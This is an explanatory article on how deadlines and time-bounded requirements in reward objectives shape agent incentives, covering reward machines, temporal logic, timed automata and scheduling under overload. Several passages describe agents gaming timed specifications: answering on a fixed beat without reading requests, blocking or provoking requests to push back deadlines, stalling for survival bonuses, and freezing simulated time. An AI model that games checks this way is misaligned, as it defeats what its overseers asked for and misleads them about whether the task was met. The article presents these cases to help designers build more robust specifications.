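# How deadlines and time-bounded requirements in objectives shape agent incentives

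## What a time requirement adds to an agent's objective

A time requirement is the part of an agent's objective that specifies when something must happen, whether by a certain moment, not before one, for a set length of time, or within a window. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, from a program that drives a simulated taxi to a language model that works on a codebase for hours. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Much of the vocabulary for time requirements comes from engineers who build timed systems such as railway signals and patient monitors.

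A time requirement changes what an agent has reason to do. A delivery robot that earns its reward only for parcels delivered by noon has a reason to take risks at 11:58 and no reason to deliver at 12:01.

### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The model has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can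 it collects. Searching yields more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and it gets a reward of −3.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the can collector. The process is Markov because the current state and action determine the probabilities of everything that comes next, however the robot got there. The textbook chapter treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that still affects the future. The designer has to make sure it does, which is harder when the objective includes time requirements.

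*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The total reward over a run is called the return, and it usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on, so each further step of delay shrinks a reward's weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is delayed by 15 steps and 0.84 if it is delayed by 17. Discounting therefore favours earlier rewards even when there is no deadline.

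The horizon is how far ahead rewards count. Some tasks go on indefinitely, while others are divided into episodes, which are separate runs with a beginning and an end, such as plays of a game. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a finite-horizon model in which every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the rewards and transition probabilities may change from step to step.

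Designers can give an agent a reason to finish quickly without a time requirement, for example by subtracting 1 from a robot's reward for every step it spends in a maze. That penalty is the same for the hundredth step as for the first. Under a strict deadline at step 100, the robot loses nothing by finishing at step 21 instead of step 20, but it loses the entire reward for finishing if it gets out at step 101 instead of step 100.

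### Why timing makes a reward depend on history

Suppose the office robot also brings coffee, and earns a reward for each delivery within five steps of an order. It stands at the desk with a cup in its gripper. Handing over the cup should earn the reward if the order came three steps ago, but not if it came nine steps ago. A state that records only the robot's position and the cup is the same in both cases, so no function of that state and the action can assign the reward correctly. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, used a reward for achieving a goal within k steps of a request as an example of a specification that is natural to write but depends on history.

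Such a reward is non-Markovian. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, uses a formal definition, adapted from earlier work, in which the reward function takes the whole history of states and actions as its input. A reward can also be non-Markovian without a time requirement. In the paper's example, a robot should open a freezer door, take something out and then close the door, so the order of events matters but the time does not.

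An agent that cannot see the relevant history cannot adjust its behavior to it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a coffee robot that may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of requests, depending on how often people ask for it and how much it costs to make. The solution is to add the missing information to the state, in this case a variable that tracks whether there is an order the robot has not yet served. According to the paper, this kind of fix is possible in all but pathological cases.

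A deadline needs slightly more memory than that. Bacchus and colleagues add yes-or-no variables about the past, each of which the agent can update from the values one step earlier. A five-step deadline needs only five, such as "the order came one step ago" and "the order came within the last two steps", continuing up to five steps. "Within the last three steps" is true now if, one step ago, the order was just coming in or "within the last two steps" was already true. A deadline that runs from the start of the episode is easier, because the step number is the only timing history that matters and the finite-horizon model already lets rewards vary with it, though the policy has to depend on the step number too.

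A reward machine provides this kind of memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it in *Reward Machines* as a finite-state machine, a small set of stages with transitions between them, that runs alongside the environment. Events such as "picked up the coffee" move the machine from stage to stage, and the current stage determines how the agent earns reward. Coffee delivery has two stages. The agent earns nothing in the first, and picking up coffee moves the machine to the second. Reaching the office during the second stage earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. In one version, stepping on a decoration at any point ends the task with no reward.

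The same step into the office can thus earn a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the machine's stage. The reward is non-Markovian in the environment state alone but Markovian in the environment state and machine stage together, so ordinary learning methods apply again if the policy takes both as input.

A reward machine has finitely many stages, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened. It can track a short deadline because it updates once per step, so a chain of five stages can count to five. But a deadline of ten thousand steps would need a chain of ten thousand stages. If the deadline is in seconds and the agent can choose how long to wait, the machine cannot track it, because it registers events and not the time between them. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that existing reward machines cannot express timing constraints.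 It adds clocks to them, an idea borrowed from timed automata, which are finite-state machines that can test and reset clocks.

### Kinds of time requirement

*A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time System Verification with UPPAAL* (Vogel, Carwehl and colleagues, 2022) lists recurring forms of time requirement, including minimum duration, maximum duration, recurrence and response. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) added similar operators to PDDL, the standard language of automated-planning competitions. Five kinds of time requirement cover most cases in an agent's objective.

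| Kind | What it demands | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Latest finish | Done by a given time | A taxi picks up its passenger by ten o'clock |
| Earliest start | Not before a given time | A lorry does not unload before seven in the morning |
| Minimum duration | Kept up for at least a given time | A light stays on for 10 seconds after a sensor detects movement |
| Window | Only, or throughout, a given interval | A secure door opens only within 20 seconds of someone inserting a card |
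| Repeated response | Each time one thing happens, another follows soon enough | An alarm sounds within 3 seconds whenever a sensor detects movement |

The light, door and alarm examples come from *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (González, Cristiá and Luna, 2024). A door that never opens satisfies the door requirement, because a time window allows action without giving a reason to act. The same is true of an earliest start time, so an agent with nothing else in its objective may as well do nothing. For the light, new movement while it is on restarts the ten seconds.

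A time window can also require a condition to hold throughout. Planning.wiki, a reference site for planning languages, illustrates PDDL's "hold-during" operator with a lorry that must be in its car park from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. By contrast, a plumber who promises to come between eight and twelve needs to turn up only once. PDDL's "hold-after" operator is weaker than an earliest-start requirement. Gerevini and Long translate it as a condition that must hold at some point after a given time, so a plan can still satisfy it if the condition also held earlier. Someone who means "not before seven" has to explicitly forbid the condition from holding before then.

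Every kind of time requirement also needs a starting point. Vogel and colleagues give each pattern a scope: the whole run, the part before some event, the part after it, or the stretch between two events (with a variant in which the second event may never happen). Their running example is a body-sensor network that must detect an emergency within 250 milliseconds of a sensor reporting high risk. If the 250 milliseconds started when the patient fell ill, the requirement would be different and probably impossible to meet.

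### Deadlines, time limits and time budgets

A deadline is the part of an objective that sets the latest time by which something must happen. Missing it lowers the agent's reward because someone chose to penalize lateness. A time limit is the point at which the software cuts off a training episode or a run, whether or not the objective mentions it. A time budget is an amount of time, steps or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) that someone tells the agent it may use.

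A single job can have several kinds of time constraint, each with a different value. For example, a report might be due at five o'clock, the server might stop every process after two hours, and the agent's instructions might mention ninety minutes. If nothing in the objective refers to the ninety minutes, the agent loses no reward by overrunning them. The two-hour cut-off ends the work whatever the objective contains. If the agent is instructed to keep working for ninety minutes, that is a requested duration, which sets a minimum rather than the maximum a budget would set.

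Time limits can become deadlines that nobody chose. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) distinguish tasks in which the limit is part of the problem from tasks with no natural end, in which designers cut episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience. By default, the standard simulated-robot benchmarks in their experiments treated reaching the time limit as the end of the task. An agent trained that way learns that nothing after the cut-off counts, even if the designer wanted a robot that walks indefinitely.

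When the time limit is a real part of the task, the state should include the remaining time. In otherwise identical situations, the best action can depend on whether two steps or two hundred remain. An agent whose input includes the remaining time is called time-aware.

### Behaviours to watch for

*Rushing* means giving up quality, safety or certainty to finish sooner. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem called Queue of Cars. The agent drives behind slow traffic, nine slots from an exit, and earns a reward of 1 if it gets there before the time limit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of causing a collision that ends the episode.

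Suppose an agent is one slot from the exit and does not discount future rewards. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and queueing with probability 0.5, so it overtakes. With two steps left, it does better to queue first and overtake only if that fails. This succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking at once. The road is the same in both cases, and only the remaining time differs. Colliding and arriving late are equally bad for the agent, because in either case it loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned.

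The same calculation can also lead an agent to *give up early*, meaning it stops trying because success in time looks impossible or not worth the effort. Another of Pardo and colleagues' problems uses a grid with two goals worth 50 and 20 points, a penalty of 1 for each move, and a limit of three steps per episode. The time-aware agent heads for the nearest goal if it can reach one in time, and otherwise stays where it is. Bacchus and colleagues describe a delivery agent that has five steps to fill an order, where bad weather can make any attempt too risky to be worth starting. Both agents act correctly under their objectives. Their inaction is a fault only if the people who asked for the result would have valued a late or partial one.

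*Stalling* is letting time pass because that in itself raises the return. Many walking tasks for simulated robots give a small bonus for every time step on which the robot has not fallen over. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent without a clock, trained with no discounting on a one-legged hopping robot, learned to actively stay in place and collect at least that bonus.

A procrastinating agent, by contrast, need not earn anything while it waits. *Procrastination* is repeatedly putting off an action the agent plans to take, because at each moment one more delay looks better. Suppose an agent can hand in its work whenever it likes, each step of polishing raises the reward for handing in by 10 per cent, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. One more step then multiplies the discounted value of handing in by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. Because this multiplier is above 1 at every step, the agent always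 prefers to keep polishing and never hands anything in.

Waiting is often harmless. The can-collecting robot waits to save its battery, and a driver waits at a red light. Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem is the clearest case. The agent starts in a safe state where staying put earns nothing. It can jump once to a second state for a reward of 1, but it is then trapped there and receives −1 on every later step. The best policy is to stay until the final step and then jump. The agent isn't stalling, because it earns nothing while it waits, and it isn't procrastinating, because it does act at a definite moment.

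But if the world continues after that final step, the agent has jumped into a trap, and its policy shows *disregard for what follows the deadline*. The hopping robot shows the same disregard. It had 300 steps to travel as far as possible, and its input included the time remaining. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish", and it would have fallen over had the simulation continued.

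Because these behaviours come from different parts of an objective, the order in which the designer works matters. The designer first states the requirement exactly, including what starts the clock. Next, the designer sets the penalty for lateness and then the discount factor, because discounting also makes late rewards smaller and can distort a penalty that ignores it. The designer can then build a reward the agent can learn from, train the agent, and check it for each of the behaviours above. More training will not fix a driver that overtakes on its last step, because it already maximises its return. The designer has to change the penalty for a collision or a late arrival.

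## Writing the requirement with clocks

A time requirement is exact when a program can read the record of a run and decide whether the run met it. "The agent answers every request within 5 seconds" is not exact, because it doesn't specify whether one answer can settle two requests or whether an answer at exactly 5 seconds is in time. Engineers who verify timed systems remove these ambiguities with two notations: temporal logic, which states the requirement as a formula, and timed automata, which check it with clocks.

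### "Eventually" and "always"

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, treats a run as an endless sequence of moments. The formula F φ, read "eventually φ", holds at a moment if φ holds then or at some later moment. G φ, read "always φ", holds if φ holds then and at every later moment. The formula G(request → F answer) combines the two and means that whenever a request comes in, an answer comes then or later.

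This formula sets no deadline. An agent that takes a year over each answer satisfies it, and so does one that takes one second over its first answer, two over its second and a hundred over its hundredth. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, call this pattern of growing delays undesirable in a system built to a specification. Only an agent that postpones an answer forever violates the formula, and no finite record can show that it has, because the answer might still come after the record ends.

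Training episodes end, so a requirement to answer "eventually" has a deadline. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of LTL for finite runs, in which F answer ("eventually answer") is false if the run stops without an answer. The agent therefore has the whole episode to answer a request made at the start, but only two seconds to answer one made two seconds before the cut-off.

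### Bounds without a number

Designers often leave the number out because they do not know it yet. It may depend on hardware that nobody has chosen. Two repairs require that some bound exists without specifying its value.

In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger start with schedulers, the programs that decide which task runs next. A scheduler is fair if it never ignores a task forever. With two tasks l and r, the schedule l r l l r l l l r … is fair, yet r waits longer each time. Finitary fairness also requires a fixed limit k, which can be any size, on how many times in a row the scheduler passes over a waiting task.

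A fair scheduler with finite memory always meets this stronger condition. If it could pass over r more times in a row than it has internal states, it would be in the same state twice during that streak. It could then repeat the steps between those two points forever, which would be unfair. This argument fails for randomized schedulers. A scheduler that tosses a coin at every step will almost surely run both tasks infinitely often, but it will also almost surely produce a streak of any given length eventually. Alur and Henzinger therefore exclude randomized schedulers, which matters here because many learned policies choose their actions at random.

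Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, add a "prompt eventually" operator to LTL. A system satisfies a formula with this operator only if a single bound k on the waiting time works for all of its runs. Their example of a system that satisfies plain "eventually" without such a bound amounts to a lamp with three states. The lamp is on in the first state, where it can stay for any length of time. It then goes off for one step and comes back on for good. Every run reaches a point from which the lamp stays on, but a run that loops k times in the first state takes more than k steps to get there, so no single k works for all runs.

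To check for such a bound, Kupferman and colleagues colour the steps of a run in alternating green and red blocks and require every prompt "eventually" to come true within two blocks. If each block has at most k steps, every wait lasts at most 2k steps. Checking a system this way is in the same complexity class as checking it against ordinary LTL.

Both repairs are too weak to serve as a deadline because k could be a billion, and any finite log is consistent with some k. They are useful for proving that a design will not slow down without limit, but a designer who can specify a numerical bound should put it in the formula.

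### Putting the number in the formula

Metric temporal logic, or MTL, dates from 1990 and attaches a time interval to each operator. F≤5 answer means that an answer comes within the next 5 time units, so the requirement becomes

G(request → F≤5 answer).

A finite record can now show a failure, because once a request has gone unanswered for more than 5 seconds, nothing that happens later can change that.

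If time moves in whole steps, the bound is only shorthand. F≤2 answer means "an answer now, at the next step, or at the one after that", which LTL can already express with its "next" operator. The written-out formula grows with the bound, as does the chain of stages in a reward machine.

The five kinds of time requirement from the previous section all have short formulas. The sign ¬ means "not", and P≤20 means "at some moment in the last 20 time units".

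| Kind | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Latest finish | A taxi picks up its passenger by ten (run starts at nine, time in minutes) | F≤60 pickup |
| Earliest start | A lorry does not unload before seven (run starts at midnight, time in hours) | G<7 ¬unload |
| Minimum duration | A light stays on for 10 seconds after movement | G(movement → G≤10 light) |
| Window | A door opens only within 20 seconds of a card | G(open → P≤20 card) |
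| Repeated response | An alarm sounds within 3 seconds of movement | G(movement → F≤3 alarm) |

The taxi and lorry formulas measure time from the start of the run. The other three measure it from an event, so each has an extra G around it.

Writing the formula down also makes it easier to look for ways to satisfy it without doing the intended task. In the request formula, one answer settles every request of the previous 5 seconds, so an agent can satisfy it by sending an answer every 5 seconds without reading any requests. An agent that stops requests from reaching it also satisfies the formula. If each request needs its own answer, the formula has to match each answer to its request, for example by giving both the same number.

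The designer also has to decide whether the checker evaluates the formula continuously or only when an event occurs. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a system stays in state a for 3.2 seconds and then moves to state c. The formula F≤2 F c requires that at some moment within the first 2 seconds, c is still to come. Continuous checking finds such a moment at second 1, but event-based checking finds none because no event occurs before 3.2 seconds. The two methods agree on the request formula, since requests and answers are both events. They can disagree when a formula nests operators or refers to a state that lasts.

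Checking one finished log against an MTL formula is easy, but proving that every possible run of a design satisfies the formula is much harder, and Bouyer and colleagues report that no algorithm can do it for all of MTL. Much of the difficulty comes from punctual requirements such as "exactly 5 seconds later". Alur, Feder and Henzinger (1996), in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, restored decidability by banning intervals that consist of a single instant. If every interval also starts at zero or has no upper end, the problem is in no higher complexity class than for plain LTL. "Within 5 seconds" meets both conditions, so a designer who writes "exactly" where "within" would do may make the design much harder to verify.

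### From formula to timed automaton

A timed automaton checks a timed requirement step by step. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) defines it as a finite-state machine with a finite set of clocks that all run at the same speed. Each transition has an input event, a guard and a list of clocks to reset. The guard is a condition on the clock values, such as x ≤ 5, and the automaton can take the transition only if the guard holds. A reset sets a clock to zero, so a clock always shows the time since its last reset.

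The input is a timed word, an infinite sequence of events paired with their times, such as (request, 1.0), (answer, 3.2) and so on. The times must strictly increase and grow without bound.

The 5-second requirement needs two states, *idle* and *waiting*, and one clock x. The automaton starts in *idle*.

| State | Event | Guard | Reset | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | request | none | x | waiting |
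| idle | answer | none | none | idle |
| waiting | request | none | none | waiting |
| waiting | answer | x ≤ 5 | none | idle |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. Alur and Dill mostly use Büchi acceptance, under which the automaton accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here the only accepting state is *idle*. If an answer comes late, the automaton has no transition to take and rejects the run. If an answer never comes, the automaton stays in *waiting* forever, so it also rejects the run.

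The third row of the table is easy to get wrong. A new request must not reset the clock while an earlier one is still open. Suppose it did, and requests came at 0, 4, 8 and 12 seconds with a single answer at 16. The clock would show 4 and the run would pass, although the first request had waited 16 seconds. An agent that can provoke new requests, perhaps by asking the user to repeat the question, could put off its deadline indefinitely. Without the reset, x is the age of the oldest open request, so an answer that meets that request's deadline also meets the later ones.

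One clock is enough only because one answer satisfies all open requests. If every request needs its own answer, the automaton has to track each open request separately. It has finitely many states and clocks, so it can do this only if there is a fixed limit on how many requests can be open at once.

For real logs, which are finite, the designer can add a third state, *missed*. The automaton enters this state as soon as x passes 5 in *waiting* and never leaves it. Roy and colleagues describe earlier reinforcement-learning work that used timed automata as monitors and gave a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Their own timed reward machines allow finer-grained rewards.

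If a log stops 2 seconds after an unanswered request and the deadline has not yet passed, the run has neither passed nor failed. A checker with only those two verdicts would have to return one that the log does not support. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use a score that is positive when a run satisfies a formula and negative when it does not. While the run is unfinished, they compute a lower and an upper limit for its final score. If the lower limit is negative and the upper limit is positive, the verdict is still open.

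Many later versions of timed automata also give states an invariant, a clock condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there. Alur and Dill's original automata have no invariants, but the games in *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003) do. The guard x ≤ 5 allows an answer up to second 5, whereas the invariant x ≤ 5 on *waiting* forbids the automaton to stay in that state past second 5. An invariant is appropriate in a model of a machine that engineers know to be fast enough, but it is a mistake in a checker, because it assumes that the answer arrives on time, which is what the checker should test.

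### Regions

A clock can have any non-negative real value, so even the two-state automaton can be in infinitely many situations. Alur and Dill proved that analysis needs only a finite number of classes of these situations, which they call regions. If guards compare clocks only with whole numbers, then 3.2 and 3.7 satisfy the same guards. Once a clock has passed the largest number in any of its guards, its exact value no longer matters.

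For one clock whose largest constant is 5, the regions are the six integers from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. That makes 12 regions, or 2c + 2 for a largest constant c. Two states and 12 regions give at most 24 combinations, which a program can search like any finite graph to check whether the automaton accepts any run. If it accepts none, the requirement is impossible to meet, as when one team demands an answer within 5 seconds and another demands a 6-second review before each answer.

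The request automaton needs only two classes of clock values, up to 5 and above 5. Automata with several clocks need the finer division because the analysis depends on which clock will reach its next whole number first. If x is 0.3 and y is 0.7, y reaches 1 before x does, so a region also records the order of the fractional parts. Two clocks with largest constants 2 and 1 produce 28 regions, and the worst-case number grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

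Guards can contain fractions, because the designer can choose a unit of time that makes every limit a whole number. If the same specification also contains a limit of 250 milliseconds, the designer can use 250 milliseconds as the unit. Then 5 seconds becomes 20 units, and the clock has 42 regions. With a unit of 1 millisecond, it would have 10,002.

### Whole-number and continuous clocks

Alur and Dill compare three models of time. In the discrete model, events happen only at whole-number times, which suits an agent that acts once per step. In the "fictitious-clock" model, events can happen at any time but the log records only the last whole tick. In the dense model, which they prefer for physical processes, the log records exact real-valued times.

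The fictitious clock is the relevant model when a log has coarse timestamps. Suppose the deadline is 5 seconds. A request at 0.0 seconds and an answer at 5.9 are logged as 0 and 5, so the answer passes although it is 0.9 seconds late. To guarantee that every passing answer meets the deadline, the designer has to require a logged difference of at most 4. That fails some on-time answers, such as one at 5.1 to a request at 0.9, which took 4.2 seconds but has a logged difference of 5. A shorter tick reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

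Some requirements can be met only in continuous time. Alur and Dill construct one in which each response must come faster than the one before, for instance after 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 seconds. On a fixed grid, however fine, delays cannot keep shrinking forever, so no run meets the requirement. Few agents need such a requirement. For an agent that acts in steps, whole-number clocks are simpler, although they do not make verification easier in the worst case. If every step also takes at least one tick, the agent cannot act without time passing.

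### Runs in which time stops

Suppose a request arrives at time 0 and the agent acts at ½, ¾, ⅞ of a second and so on, halving the time left until 1 second with each action, but never answers. This is a Zeno run, an infinite run in which time converges to a finite value. The agent takes infinitely many actions, but the clock never reaches 1 second, so it never reaches 5 and the automaton never enters *missed*. By that test, the agent is never late. Alur and Dill's definition of a timed word excludes such runs by requiring the times to eventually pass every finite value.

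A physical agent can't take infinitely many actions in a finite time (a Zeno run), but a simulated agent can take thousands of actions at a single simulated moment if the clock advances only when the agent chooses to wait. A penalty for lateness gives the agent an incentive to do this. In Roy and colleagues' model, every action takes one time unit in addition to any delay the agent chooses, so Zeno runs are impossible.

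A timelock is a situation in which time cannot pass and no action is possible. For example, if *waiting* has the invariant x ≤ 5 and the 6-second review puts the guard x ≥ 6 on the answer, the automaton can neither stay nor leave when x reaches 5, so the run ends. A proof about all infinite runs excludes this one, so "no run misses the deadline" is true of the runs it covers, even though the real agent would be late.

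Stopping time can even be a winning strategy when the model includes an opponent. In de Alfaro and colleagues' timed games, each of two players secretly proposes a delay and an action, and the proposal with the shorter delay takes effect. Suppose player 1 wants to stay in a safe area forever, and player 2 can force it out after 4 time units. Player 1 can propose doing nothing after a delay of 0 in every round, so 4 time units never pass.

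Earlier definitions of winning did not solve this for all goals. One required a player to reach its goal and make time go on forever, which is impossible if the opponent can block time. Under another, a player won by reaching its goal, provided that time went on forever or the player was not to blame for stopping it. With that rule, a player who needs to reach some place after time 1 loses to an opponent who freezes the clock at 0. A third let a blameless player win even when time went on and the player missed its goal, so both sides could win the same game.

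De Alfaro and colleagues separate the two cases. For player *i* with goal Φ, the winning runs are

(Φ ∩ td) ∪ (Blameless*ᵢ* \ td),

where td is the set of runs in which time grows without limit, and Blameless*ᵢ* is the set in which player *i*'s move takes effect only finitely often. If time goes on, the player must reach its goal. If time stops, the player wins only if it was not responsible. The player who always proposes a delay of 0 now loses. If both players keep stopping the clock, neither wins.

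One of their games shows how blame is assigned. Player 1 can win by acting while a clock is strictly between 0 and 1, but player 2 can reset that clock. Player 1 proposes to act after ½ a time unit, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on. If player 2 acts first every time, the total time never exceeds 1, and player 2 is to blame for stopping time.

Under this rule, solving the games takes exponential time in the worst case. Players may also need memory, because a player that has reached its goal must remember that it has done so and then let time advance. In a simulator with one agent, a version that needs less computation fails any run in which the agent's own zero-time actions keep time from advancing.

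### A checklist for reviewing a timed specification

A reviewer can write most of these cases by hand and run them through the checker. The numbers are for the 5-second requirement.

1. Requests at 0, 4, 8 and 12, with one answer at 16, must fail.
2. For an answer at exactly 5 seconds, the reviewer should know the right verdict before running the case.
3. Two requests and one answer should pass only if the designer wants one answer to settle both.
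4. An answer every 5 seconds with no requests will probably pass. Something else in the objective then has to reward useful answers.
5. A request 2 seconds before the time limit, with no answer, should come out as undecided.
6. A thousand actions without any movement of the clock should be impossible or should fail.
7. Every "eventually" without a number needs one, or a reason for leaving it out.
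8. Every state with an invariant needs a transition that the automaton can take before the invariant expires.
9. At least one run in which the agent does the job properly must pass.

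## Choosing what a late result is worth

A timed specification determines whether a result is late, but a reward also has to set the size of the penalty for lateness. The size matters most when there isn't enough time for everything, because the agent then has to finish some work late or drop it, and it will choose whichever loses the least reward. Engineers have studied this choice in schedulers since at least the early 1970s. A scheduler is a simple agent because it only decides which job runs next, and someone has written down what each job is worth.

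### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

*Competitive On-Line Scheduling for Overloaded Real-Time Systems* (Koren, 1993) classifies deadlines by what happens after a miss. A deadline is hard if missing it can make the whole system fail, as when a nuclear power plant is slow to cool an overheated reactor. It is firm if a late result is worthless but does no further damage. A program that reads characters from an antenna with very little storage has firm deadlines, because any characters it does not collect in time are lost. A deadline is soft if a late result keeps some value. An aircraft's computer might have to update the plane's position every 100 milliseconds to keep it accurate to 25 metres. The computer should still finish a late update, because skipping it would lose more accuracy than the delay does.

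Some papers call firm deadlines "hard", so a designer who finds "hard deadline" in a list of requirements should ask whether a late result would do damage or merely be useless.

A finite penalty cannot fully express a hard deadline, because the agent may still risk missing the deadline for a large enough gain. If missing it loses the agent 1,000 points, the agent will accept an extra 0.5 per cent chance of missing it to gain anything more than 5 points. Koren's rule for hard real-time systems is that overload should never occur, so the designer has to provide enough processing power for the worst case.

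### Time-utility functions

A time-utility function gives the value of a job's result depending on when the job finishes. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, E. Douglas Jensen devised the idea in 1975 to schedule the radar of an American anti-ballistic-missile system. Jensen, Locke and Tokuda (1985) presented it publicly in *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Operating Systems*.

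For a firm deadline, the function is flat until the deadline and then drops to zero. For a soft one, it declines after the deadline at whatever rate the designer chooses. Locke's later work also included functions that rise to a critical point and then fall, for jobs that should not finish too early. For the lorry that may not unload before seven, the function could be zero until seven.

The scheduler tries to maximize the sum of these values over all jobs. Since the function depends only on the finishing time, a job that is 90 per cent complete adds nothing to the sum. The sum can also favour a schedule that misses many deadlines. Baruah, Koren and colleagues point out in *On-line Scheduling in the Presence of Overload* that a scheduler may abandon many low-value jobs for a single high-value one. If an urgent report is worth 50 points and each routine reply is worth 1, the agent should skip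 as many as 49 replies to finish the report.

### When every deadline can be met

A penalty for lateness has no effect if nothing is ever late, so it helps to check first whether the agent has enough time. *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) gives a test for tasks that share one processor. The test assumes that each task recurs at a fixed interval, always takes the same time to run, must finish before its next request, and does not depend on the other tasks. It also assumes that the scheduler can interrupt any task and resume it later, and that the run times include the time spent switching between tasks.

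A task that needs C units of processor time every T units uses a fraction C/T of the processor, and the sum of these fractions over all tasks is the utilization. Liu and Layland proved that the earliest-deadline-first rule, which always runs the job with the nearest deadline, meets every deadline if and only if utilization is at most 1. If utilization is above 1, the tasks need more time than there is. If the rule misses a deadline, the processor must have worked without a break through some stretch leading up to it, on jobs due by that deadline, and still not finished them. Those jobs arrived and fell due within the stretch but needed more time than it contained, which is impossible when utilization is at most 1.

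Many systems instead give each task a fixed priority. The best fixed order puts the most frequent task first. With n tasks, it is guaranteed to meet every deadline if utilization is at most

n(2^(1/n) − 1).

This limit is about 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. Some sets of tasks above the limit still work, but the formula does not guarantee that they will.

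Liu and Layland compare the two rules on three tasks that recur every 3, 4 and 5 time units. The first two tasks take 1 unit each. Under earliest-deadline-first, the third task can take up to 2.08 units. Under fixed priorities, it can take only 1, because the other two tasks each run twice in the first 5 units.

Liu and Layland describe regular requests and constant run times as perhaps the least defensible of their assumptions. But even when jobs arrive irregularly, earliest-deadline-first meets every deadline on one processor if any schedule could, a result Koren credits to Michael Dertouzos.

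### One job too many

Suppose four jobs are ready at time 0. Job X needs 6 units of time and is due at 8. Jobs J1, J2 and J3 need 4 units each and are due at 9, 13 and 17. X and J1 together need 10 units by time 9, so at least one job has to be late or go undone.

A scheduler that uses earliest-deadline-first and runs late jobs to completion finishes X at 6, J1 at 10, J2 at 14 and J3 at 18. The last three are each one unit late. If the scheduler skips J1, it finishes X at 6, J2 at 10 and J3 at 14, all on time.

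*Value vs Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions* (1995) uses the term "domino effect" for this kind of chain reaction, in which one late job makes all the later ones late. Locke's experiments showed that earliest-deadline-first is prone to it. The chain in the example depends on letting J1 run past its deadline. A scheduler that stopped J1 at time 9 would waste the three units of work already done on it, but would still finish J2 at 13 and J3 at 17, exactly on time.

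Whether to drop J1 depends on how lateness is penalized. Suppose each finished job scores 10 points minus a late penalty, and a dropped job scores 0. The table shows the total score for three plans: finishing all four jobs in deadline order, dropping J1, and leaving J1 until last, which makes it 9 units late.

| Late penalty | All four in deadline order | J1 dropped | J1 last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 points (firm deadline) | 10 | **30** | **30** |
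| 4 points, however late | 28 | 30 | **36** |
| 1 point per unit | **37** | 30 | 31 |
| 1 point per unit, at most 2 points | 37 | 30 | **38** |
| 4 points per unit, no maximum | 28 | **30** | 4 |
| Square of the units late | **37** | 30 | −41 |

Under the firm deadline, finishing J1 late earns no more than dropping it, so if running the job reduces the agent's reward at all, the agent does better to drop J1 once it will be late. The antenna program should do this. But if the person who asked for J1 would gladly accept it one unit late, the firm deadline doesn't match what they want. The firm deadline also gives the agent a reason to gamble when time is short, like the overtaking driver in Queue of Cars.

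The penalty of 1 point per unit favours finishing everything slightly late. That works when four people can each wait a little, but not when an agent's late jobs hold up a meeting.

If a late charge applies only on delivery, raising it can lead the agent to drop a job instead of finishing it on time. At 4 points per unit, finishing all four jobs incurs 12 points in late charges, while dropping J1 forfeits only the 10 points it would have earned. Dropping J1 becomes the better choice once the charge exceeds 3⅓ points per unit.

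The designer can prevent this by penalizing dropped jobs too. With a penalty of 5 points for each dropped job, dropping J1 scores 25 points and finishing all four scores 28, so finishing all four is again the best plan. The penalty should reflect how much someone loses by not getting the result. If it is far too high, the agent will keep working on jobs that nobody needs any more.

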